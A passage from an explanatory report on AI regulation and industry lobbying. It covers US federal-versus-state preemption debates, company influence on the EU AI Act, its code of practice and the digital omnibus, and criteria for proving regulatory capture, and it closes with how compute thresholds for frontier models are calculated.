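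Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats have been debating how to act quickly on AI, which has become an issue in the contest to lead them. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for a plan that includes outside evaluation of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control.

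Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with a plan to require independent evaluation and make developers legally liable, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Both measures go beyond the voluntary accord that the companies signed with Trump in September. In the House, Ted Lieu's commission on AI promised to give the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, a framework by the end of the year.

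None of this can become law without Republican help. Democrats would have at most 56 senators by the estimate in Hickenlooper's letter, but it takes 60 votes to end a filibuster and 67 to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, but the arithmetic is sound. It also means Trump could demand a return to stronger preemption as a condition of signing a bill. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard is possible but do not expect the midterms to end the patchwork of state laws.

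### One national standard or many state laws

The main argument for a national standard is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California requires a safety test before release, people in Ohio get a model shaped by that requirement, although they never voted for anyone who wrote it. States also lack the classified information and specialist staff needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. And a company that has just lost control of a model should not have to spend the first hours filling in different states' versions of the same form.

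CCIA puts the federal savings from preemption at $600 billion. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those counts are a poor measure of how much states regulate frontier safety. Pluribus News reports that state AI laws also cover discrimination, deepfakes, chatbots and algorithmic pricing, and that the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws alone. The act's sponsors named only three frontier safety laws as targets, and the three have much in common. So the patchwork of state laws is a better argument for coordinating deadlines and forms than for forbidding stricter protection.

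Supporters of state laws can point out that California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws while Congress has not, and that the federal drafts borrowed heavily from those laws, including the Illinois audits. New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez describes states as "idea beds" for a future federal law. State experiments also limit the damage from a mistake, since one state can repeal a bad rule more easily than Congress can, and other states can see what went wrong.

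Dividing power among states also makes it harder for an industry to capture all of it, because a company that persuades one governor still has to persuade the next. The RAISE Act weakens this argument because one state's concessions can spread to another. A very strict state could also impose costs on the whole country while its own voters bore only a small share.

The two sides disagree most about what happens if the federal law is weak. A national rule with strong duties and a capable agency could protect people better than three state laws could. But if a weak federal law also blocked the states, only Congress could correct it, and Congress has twice tried to preempt state AI laws and has not yet passed a frontier safety law of its own. Floor preemption guards against that danger but makes the rules somewhat less uniform. A fixed expiry date, as in the June draft, would be a reasonable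 compromise, because Congress would have to show that the federal system worked before renewing it.

### The tally in December 2026

| Outcome for the industry | What happened | Is industry pressure a good explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Won | SB 1047 lost its new agency and most penalties before harm | Yes, Anthropic asked for both in writing |
| Won | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | In part, though prominent Democrats also opposed it |
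| Won | SB 53 lost its audits, and the RAISE Act its release ban and high fines | Plausibly, but both governors had other reasons |
| Won | The White House backed preemption | Plausibly, though Trump favoured light regulation anyway |
| Lost | Congress dropped preemption from the budget and defence bills | Pressure failed against a broad coalition |
| Lost | Lamont signed SB 5 | The veto request failed |
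| Lost, for now | Trahan proposed floor preemption | The election and campaign groups pushed the other way |

In 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed a state bill that included mandatory audits. By 2026 both accepted some form of audit and hoped national rules would replace state ones. So far the companies have accepted more duties without getting a uniform standard in return. They might never get one under floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum but lets states add stricter rules.

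## How has industry pressure affected European AI law?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies in all 27 member states, so the EU already has the kind of uniform AI law that American developers want from Congress. Companies have asked for changes at every stage since 2022. They got many of them, including a delay of more than a year in the rules for high-risk systems, but the law still contains duties they wanted removed.

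### OpenAI and the high-risk label

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because one customer may use it to write poems and another to rank job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether the developer or the customer should carry the high-risk duties. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft opposed putting them on the developer by default.

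Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to obtain records of OpenAI's contacts with the Commission. In September 2022 the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself high-risk. The paper recommended scrapping an amendment that would have labelled systems high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work. It also argued against applying the label to tools that draft job descriptions or exam questions.

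The European Parliament's June 2023 negotiating position left out that amendment. Legislators had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. An analyst at the digital rights group Access Now thought the exemption closely matched what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views.

OpenAI made its requests before these changes, which is some evidence of influence, but larger companies and some conservative members of the Parliament wanted the same result. The Parliament also created new duties for "foundation models", its term for powerful models with many possible uses. These duties were lighter than the high-risk ones, and OpenAI said it supported the separate category. Nevertheless, in May, the same month he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, Sam Altman had warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, though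 he soon withdrew the threat.

### What companies requested in the final negotiations

In the second half of 2023, the Parliament, the Commission and the national governments negotiated the final text in private. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) drew on position papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to governments. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it published the papers, so readers can check its interpretation.

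Meta's 134-page paper imitated the negotiators' working document. It set out the three institutions' versions side by side and put "Meta's suggestion" in the column where the compromise would normally go. Few charities could afford to do that for dozens of articles.

The companies' requests had mixed success:

| Request in 2023 | What the final Act says |
|---|---|
| Remove references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Developers may test their largest models themselves |
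| Cover only the most capable models (Microsoft) | Nearly all general-purpose models have basic duties |
| Reject a stricter tier for advanced models (Google) | Stricter duties apply above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Drop disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft) | Developers must publish a summary of their training data |
| Report energy efficiency, not environmental impact (Microsoft) | Developers must document energy use |
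| Limit transparency duties to images, audio and video (Microsoft) | Chatbots must also tell users that they are AI |

The companies' clearest success was avoiding compulsory outside testing. Their papers are not the only possible cause, because the US government had also lobbied on this point, suggesting that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

### Mistral, Cédric O and two governments

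The biggest threat to the rules on foundation models came from inside Europe. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of these models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) attributes the French and German position largely to two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

Mistral was less than a year old and had 22 employees when it opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). Cédric O, a former French minister and one of Mistral's founding advisers, was in charge of EU relations. As a minister in 2022, O had said that Europe needed more regulation. A year later he wrote that the AI Act's rules on models would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped organise an open letter against the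 Act that 150 companies signed.

The release of ChatGPT between those two statements might explain the change, but O also had a financial interest. Corporate Europe Observatory says his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million, and that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government.

Mistral had exceptional access to the French government. Its representatives and Stanislas Polu, who had founded another AI start-up, dined with President Emmanuel Macron. Polu wrote afterwards that the state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating uses of AI and not the models themselves, and the German government took up this argument.

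Both governments also had their own reasons. They wanted a domestic AI industry that could compete with America's, so a start-up that promised one could easily persuade them. The governments did not get everything they wanted. After 36 hours of talks in December, negotiators dropped several of the Parliament's demands, including checks on fundamental rights, but kept binding duties for models. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable". According to the Observatory, only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above the threshold for the stricter tier in March 2024.

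In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies were negotiating while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. Mistral would have wanted lighter rules anyway, so the overlap does not prove that it had, but it weakens the argument that the concessions would make Europe less dependent on American companies.

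### Meetings and declared spending

Companies have far more recorded contact with EU officials than campaigners or academics do.

| What was counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials' meetings on AI | 2023, to autumn | 84 of 97 with industry, 12 with civil society, 1 with academics |
| Meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered | 2023, to October | 185 of 277 with industry |
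| Meetings of commissioners' staff, on all subjects | 2025 | 69% with companies or business associations, 16% with NGOs |
| Declared lobbying budgets, whole digital industry | 2021, 2023, 2025 | €97 million, €113 million, €151 million |
| Declared budgets of the 23 largest technology lobbies | May 2026 | €73 million |

Corporate Europe Observatory made the first two counts. Its later figure for industry's share of the Commission's meetings was lower, at 78%. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives the industry-wide budgets. The figures for 2026 and for commissioners' staff come from LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

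The total fell from €151 million to €73 million only because the 2026 figure leaves out every organisation that declares less than €1 million. The largest budgets have grown. Meta declares at least €10 million a year, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. These self-reported amounts cover all their EU lobbying. LobbyControl, which campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, says the register has too few staff to check the data. It suspects that some lobby groups under-report, but it also found at least 16 entries that looked implausibly high.

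MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most lobbied subject in the first half of 2025, when the biggest technology companies averaged three lobbying meetings a day. Some imbalance is natural because more companies than charities have to comply with the AI Act, but officials who hear from industry seven times as often as from civil society will know much more about the cost of complying with a rule than about the people it protects.

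### The code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI spells out duties that the EU AI Act states only broadly. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still obey the Act. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* explains that such a developer has to demonstrate compliance by other means, which takes more work.

The Commission appointed 13 experts, who began drafting in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025). Google complained that other groups heavily outweighed the developers. But Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* found that developers had better access. They attended their own workshops with the people leading the drafting, and participants said the promised minutes never reached the other 350 or so organisations. Those organisations had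 to submit questions through an app and hope that others upvoted them. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers said only minor changes were possible.

Separate meetings with developers are reasonable, since they may need to discuss confidential tests. Withholding the minutes is harder to defend.

The best evidence of influence comes from changes between the second and third drafts. Google and Microsoft had asked the drafters, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one, and the drafters did so. The shared wording suggests that the two companies coordinated, though both might have copied a trade association. The companies had also objected to checking the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. The third draft called only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain information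 about that status.

The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess for their most advanced models: help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The list omits discrimination, although developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. But despite industry resistance, the code goes further than the Act by requiring outside evaluation of these models, with some exceptions.

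Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the AI Act, an objection it had raised to earlier drafts.

The threat of refusing to sign gave developers bargaining power, because a code without major signatories would have been of little use to the Commission. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials wanted to give companies just enough to make them sign. The US government also pressured the Commission by sending it a letter opposing the code. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes an August 2026 study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who warn that big technology companies increasingly help to implement the rules that govern them.

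### Who writes the technical standards

The rules for high-risk systems depend on technical standards, not on the code. For example, the Act requires such a system to be accurate but leaves the method of measuring accuracy to the standards. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and they assigned the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

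National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send delegations to JTC 21 and nominate the experts who draft the standards. Many of these experts work for companies or consultancies. EU-funded groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses may take part but cannot vote.

Drafting standards takes hours every week. In 2023 an anonymous participant in standards work told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology companies often supplied or paid the editor of a text. The participant also said that consultants did not have to name their clients, so a company might have one employee and six or seven consultants in a group. One anonymous account cannot show how common these practices are. National bodies hold the final vote, which limits companies' influence, but by then the people who attended the meetings have settled most of the text.

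The Commission had wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but the committee writing them missed that date. Companies were therefore due to comply with the high-risk rules in August 2026 without an agreed way to show that they had.

### What the digital omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on AI and data. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared the proposal with lobbying papers. The Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval to the AI part on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the rules on high-risk AI. The adopted text, described in Cooley's *Digital AI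 Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, differs from the proposal in several ways.

| Industry request | Commission's proposal | Law adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk rules until at least 12 months after standards are ready (DigitalEurope) | Tie the start to the availability of standards, with a latest date | Fixed dates: December 2027 for most systems, August 2028 for AI built into products |
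| End registration for systems in high-risk fields that their makers judge not to be high-risk (Dot Europe) | End it | Registration stays, in a simpler form |
| Allow use of sensitive personal data to correct bias in all AI systems (Google) | Allow it where necessary | Allowed, but only where strictly necessary |
| Pause the whole Act (Meta) | No general pause | No general pause |

DigitalEurope and Dot Europe are trade associations whose members include the largest American technology companies. They got most of the delay they wanted, but legislators refused to end registration. A company can exempt itself from the duties for high-risk systems by deciding that its system poses no significant risk. Without a register, regulators and journalists would struggle to find out which companies had done so.

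The omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, or the Commission's power to enforce them, which began a year later. The delay therefore helps companies that make or use AI for tasks such as hiring and credit scoring. OpenAI and Google benefit when they sell systems for those purposes, but their duties as model developers remain.

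### Late standards or lobbying?

The Commission argued that the package would cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. The case for delaying the high-risk rules was that companies needed standards to comply with them, and the standards were late. Cooley says that member states as well as companies had raised this problem, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason for the delay. This is a good argument for some delay, but the Act lets the Commission write its own technical specifications when standards are late, so postponing the rules was not the only option.

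Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl see the omnibus as a victory for the largest technology companies. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight changes the two groups examined matched industry positions. Only three of the eight concern the AI Act, and the rest concern privacy and personal data. The two groups started from the Commission's proposals and looked for lobbying papers that agreed with them, so their method cannot show how many industry requests failed. They cite Meta's call for a pause as a match for the delay, although Meta wanted much more. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* records that Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond when the Centre invited them to answer the allegations.

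Critics have a better argument about how the Commission consulted people. According to LobbyControl, 114 of the 138 people who attended the Commission's five "reality check" workshops for the digital omnibus came from companies and nine came from civil society, although the Commission said in October 2025 that it speaks "with everyone – workers, businesses, and citizens". In *By invitation only*, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) describe similarly narrow consultation on an earlier omnibus about sustainability rules. They note that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration, which prompted the Commission to start revising its consultation rules. The revision would still let a single commissioner grant exemptions.

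Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that companies and trade bodies in several industries were also dissatisfied with the simplification drive, which they found too slow and too complicated. Meta told Ireland's government that the digital omnibus "falls significantly short". The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only give Brussels more time. Campaigners, by contrast, worry that companies could use the extra time to lobby for further cuts before the rules apply.

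The data half of the package is still under negotiation, and the talks have recently moved in the industry's favour. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) quotes a March 2026 email in which Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries asked a Danish official about reports that governments were reversing some of the Commission's proposals. By October the governments had agreed a position that restored many of those proposals. Germany supported this position, and its digital minister had said a year earlier that he wanted to give AI the training data it needs. As with Mistral, a government's industrial ambitions matched a company's requests, so it is hard to tell how much difference the lobbying made.

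### Britain's postponed bill

Britain had no AI act for companies to try to change. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim more cautiously that July. Ministers then delayed the bill, reportedly in part to align with the Trump administration, and had not published one by the end of 2025. That year they signed voluntary cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but relies on developers for access.

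The delay suited developers, but that is weak evidence that they caused it. Ministers also wanted American investment and good relations with Washington, and they faced a separate dispute over AI and copyright. Any industry influence would be much harder to detect in Britain, where researchers have no draft to examine, than in Brussels, where they can compare successive drafts with what Google or Microsoft requested.

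## How can one tell whether influence has become capture?

Influence becomes capture when an industry's own efforts turn policy away from the public interest and toward what the industry wants. Most accusations offer evidence for only part of that claim. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- state what the public interest required, in terms that evidence or argument could refute;
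- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The definition Wei and colleagues use requires only that industry influence produced a harmful outcome. Carpenter and Moss also require intent, and their definition covers policy that an industry bends "consistently or repeatedly", so one weakened rule might not count. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that there is no accepted standard for how much bias counts as capture.

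The intent requirement makes cultural capture especially hard to prove. If an official comes to think like OpenAI's staff because they are friends, that counts as capture only if the company set out to shape how officials think.

### Why a match between a rule and a company's wishes proves little

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railways, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

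Looking at who gained from a rule is no more reliable, because almost any regulation makes somebody richer. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter lists reasons besides capture why a policy might match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing the industry as they would any other group, or the public and the industry may want the same thing. For example, Anthropic and the public could both want developers to report stolen models quickly.

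A company's silence about a rule is also ambiguous. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to cotton dust limits once they had complied, and inferred that the firms valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because the public likes it or because American law is hard to change. The same caution applies to Anthropic's comfort with California's SB 53, which mostly required what the company already did.

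To show more than a match between a policy and what the industry wanted, an accuser has to estimate what the policy would have been without the industry's efforts. Engstrom (2013) calls this a difficult counterfactual question. An earlier draft or another state's law can serve as a comparison, but companies may have influenced those as well.

### Which public interest?

Wei and colleagues asked the experts they interviewed what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The others included innovation, fairness, competitiveness and legal certainty, and these goals can conflict. Dropping an audit requirement might help innovation but make a dangerous release more likely, so two honest people could disagree about whether it moved policy toward the public interest. Someone alleging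 capture can't avoid this problem, but can at least say which goal the change damaged.

In an article on ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a more practical yardstick, based on the laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. An agency that keeps departing from such a law in the industry's favour may be captured. This test works better in Europe, which has an AI Act, than at the US federal level, where Congress has passed no law on frontier safety. It also fails if the industry shaped the law.

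Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety law would have given the public a net benefit of $100 million a year, and that lobbying cut this to $60 million. That is weak capture, because the public is still better off than it would be without the law. If lobbying had turned the benefit into a $10 million loss, that would be strong capture, and it would make sense to repeal the law or start again.

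Repeal is a poor remedy, though, when the industry wanted less regulation to begin with. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of influence "corrosive capture". They note that officials under President George W. Bush favoured federal preemption as a way to deregulate. If companies have weakened an AI law, repealing it may give them more of what they wanted.

### Testing New York's amendments

The RAISE Act is a good American case because the legislature passed one text in June 2025 and Governor Hochul then negotiated a weaker one. The original text is a reasonable, though disputable, measure of the public interest because elected representatives had voted for it. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the highest fines, so by that measure policy clearly moved toward what technology companies wanted.

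The evidence about cause is much weaker, because President Trump's threats and Hochul's wish to match California could explain the same changes as industry pressure. One way to separate these explanations is to find points where the companies' requests differed from California's law and see which New York followed. The main changes don't help with this, because California's law also lacks a release ban and uses a $500 million revenue threshold. Letters and meeting notes from the governor's office might help separate the explanations.

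Anyone who treats the legislature's June vote as the measure of the public interest also has to explain why legislative leaders' later agreement to the amendments counts for less. Industry influence on the RAISE Act is plausible, but the public record doesn't establish capture.

### Testing Europe's code of practice

There is better evidence that industry influence changed the EU's code of practice. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters to make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk, and the next draft did so. The request shows both intent and action by the companies, but the drafters might have made the change anyway.

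It is hard to show that the change went against the public interest. The AI Act can serve as the standard. It includes harm to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, which suggests that discrimination belonged on the compulsory list. But the Act also limits systemic risks to those specific to the capabilities of such models, and a small, old model can also discriminate against job applicants. A drafter could have moved discrimination off that list in good faith for that reason.

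The case for capture would be fairly strong if later evidence showed that signatories had stopped checking their models for discrimination and that no other law filled the gap. Even then, it would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the code still requires outside evaluation that the companies had resisted.

Few cases in any industry pass all three parts of the test. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator that Stigler also cited, comes closest, but they think the proof of cause is incomplete even there. They believe false diagnoses are now more common, so they accept that their standard may miss some real capture.

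### What businesses put in public comments

Much of the evidence about what companies did is in private emails and meetings, but agencies usually publish the comments they receive on proposed federal rules. In November 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington, used these comments to look for information capture through an excess of technical material.

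Tran and colleagues chose 40 dockets from ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file on one proposed rule or request for information, and each of these was closely related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed those shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with near-identical letters from organised campaigns, which left 2,664. A language model then extracted the citations. In a check against comments labelled by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about a fifth of what it returned was wrong.

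The table compares the number of sources each group cited with the number businesses cited, for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
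| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

\* The difference from businesses could be due to chance.

By these estimates, a comment of typical length has about four citations if it comes from a business and nearly ten if it comes from a university. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited far more law than individual companies did, which suggests that some companies leave the legal argument to their association.

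Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, because an earlier study had found this in the food industry. The pattern did not hold for AI. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. The paper's discussion says that businesses refer most often to their own research, but its figures contradict this. Of the research works that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses.

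### How far the comment study goes

These results count against a simple version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with references. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control. They also see a conflict between businesses' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" and how few sources those businesses cite.

However, the study's design limits what its results can show about overload. Comparing comments of equal length leaves out one obvious way to overwhelm an agency, which is to write very long ones. Businesses also submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group. The researchers excluded attachments such as reports, which might contain much of the excess.

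A citation count also misses information that is given without a source. If a developer tells an agency that a proposed test would take six months, and cites nothing, the agency may have nobody else to ask. People's worries about AI companies are closer to this kind of dependence than to long bibliographies.

A comment can cite many sources and still be one-sided, since a campaign group can cite 20 papers that all support its position. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the choices open to officials, because the groups cited many kinds of source. But the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, so their data do not show that the groups played this role.

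The study provides no evidence about private meetings, lobbying or hearings, where Tran and colleagues think industry has an enormous advantage. A company that can explain its case to a cabinet secretary has less need to document it in a public comment, so sparse citations could reflect either weak or strong influence. The study also couldn't measure the effect on regulation, because many of the dockets had not yet produced a rule.

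### Do comments change rules?

Older research on other industries offers some evidence about how comments affect rules. According to Tran and colleagues' review, the earliest studies found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence. Later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses and other well-resourced commenters influence final rules more than others do.

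In Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies want a record that will stand up in court while still making their own decisions.

The two findings are compatible. Businesses can win more changes than other groups even if agencies reject most of what everyone asks for. Love's result doesn't mean that two-thirds of comments failed, because a company that likes a draft may comment to keep it unchanged. If the company influenced the draft before publication, an unchanged text could be a success for the company. Love does show that an agency's mention of a company's comment is poor evidence of influence.

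The quality of comments seems to matter more than their number. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and other research found that mass comment campaigns had little measurable effect. Businesses are often well placed to supply such data, although in the AI dockets universities and civil society groups cited more research than businesses did.

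### Is AI unusually open to capture?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety rules have "enormous potential" for capture and could let powerful organisations enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson summarises three of Metcalf's reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that capture is more likely in complex technical fields, where risks are hard to measure and to reduce, and that it can develop through ordinary contact without corruption.

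Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between what policymakers learn about a technology and the industry's growing political power. Policymakers often learn what harm a technology does only after it is widely used. But wide use gives the industry money, jobs and supporters, which it can turn into political power. By the time officials know which rule they need, the industry may be strong enough to stop it. Early companies may also lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later companies may then copy that approach and leave better methods untried.

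Two features of AI politics count against capture. Stigler's theory depends on a public that isn't paying attention, and by late 2026 AI had become an election issue. The industry is also politically divided, and Callander suggests that such divisions could, at best, give companies a reason to reveal what they know about the technology when they lobby. Neither feature offers much protection when the rule is an obscure technical standard, because the largest developers may agree on it and few voters will have an opinion.

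Metcalf's argument gives regulators a reason to take precautions before they have proof, but it doesn't show that any particular law resulted from capture.

### Accusations as a political tactic

An accusation of capture can help whoever makes it. For *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) asked interest groups about 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, giving every group the same definition of capture. Groups involved in the same decision still disagreed about whether the definition fitted, and those that had not got what they wanted were more likely to say it did.

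Yackee suggests that groups may use the capture label to discredit decisions they dislike. The losers may also sometimes have been right, since an industry's opponents would lose if it had captured the decision. The correlation between losing and alleging capture can't separate resentment from accurate observation, but the disagreement among participants shows that a participant's word is not enough to establish capture.

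In AI, the accusation of capture has often served as an argument against regulation. During the AI summit in Britain in November 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* addressed the claim that government rules would benefit only the biggest companies, and replied that even their challengers were asking government to intervene. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that profit-seeking companies can use sincere safety campaigners as cover. That may be true of a particular rule, but it isn't a reason to reject safety rules in general. Carpenter and Moss object to demands that government abandon a policy because capture is suspected.

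Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture made while a debate is still going on can confuse it or do harm. David Sacks's attack on Anthropic's November plan had this problem, since Congress hadn't enacted any of it.

Critics of the industry can overreach in the same way if they treat a catalogue of tactics, like the one Birhane and colleagues compiled, as proof of capture. Evidence that companies used a tactic doesn't show that it changed policy or that the public was worse off for it.

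A very strict standard of proof benefits companies, because they hold many of the documents that could show what they asked for and why. If nobody may criticise their influence until all three parts of the test are met, a company can avoid criticism by keeping those documents private. It is fairer to let critics state whichever part the evidence supports. For example, people can object to how the EU's code came to treat discrimination without having proved capture.

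## What technical knowledge does it take to judge an AI rule?

Many AI rules depend on a few numbers. Checking those numbers takes arithmetic, some statistics and a basic understanding of how developers train and test models, but rarely the ability to build one. An official without this basic knowledge can't tell whether a company's proposed threshold would cover the models people worry about, or whether its test results support its claims.

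### Counting training operations

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. For a language model, the usual estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words, that the model learns from. To process one token, a computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

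Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵

This model is below the American threshold but above the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's stricter duties begin.

The formula covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. SB 53 counts both stages, so if reinforcement learning took another 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would cover the model. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model with a large advertised size may therefore have taken less computing to train than it seems.

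A fixed threshold also goes out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that training methods become about six times more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, the method separates the effect of better software from that of more computing by comparing the trend in models' capabilities with the computing power used to train them. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. Even a threshold of 10²⁵, which Anthropic has proposed, would miss it after about 15 months.

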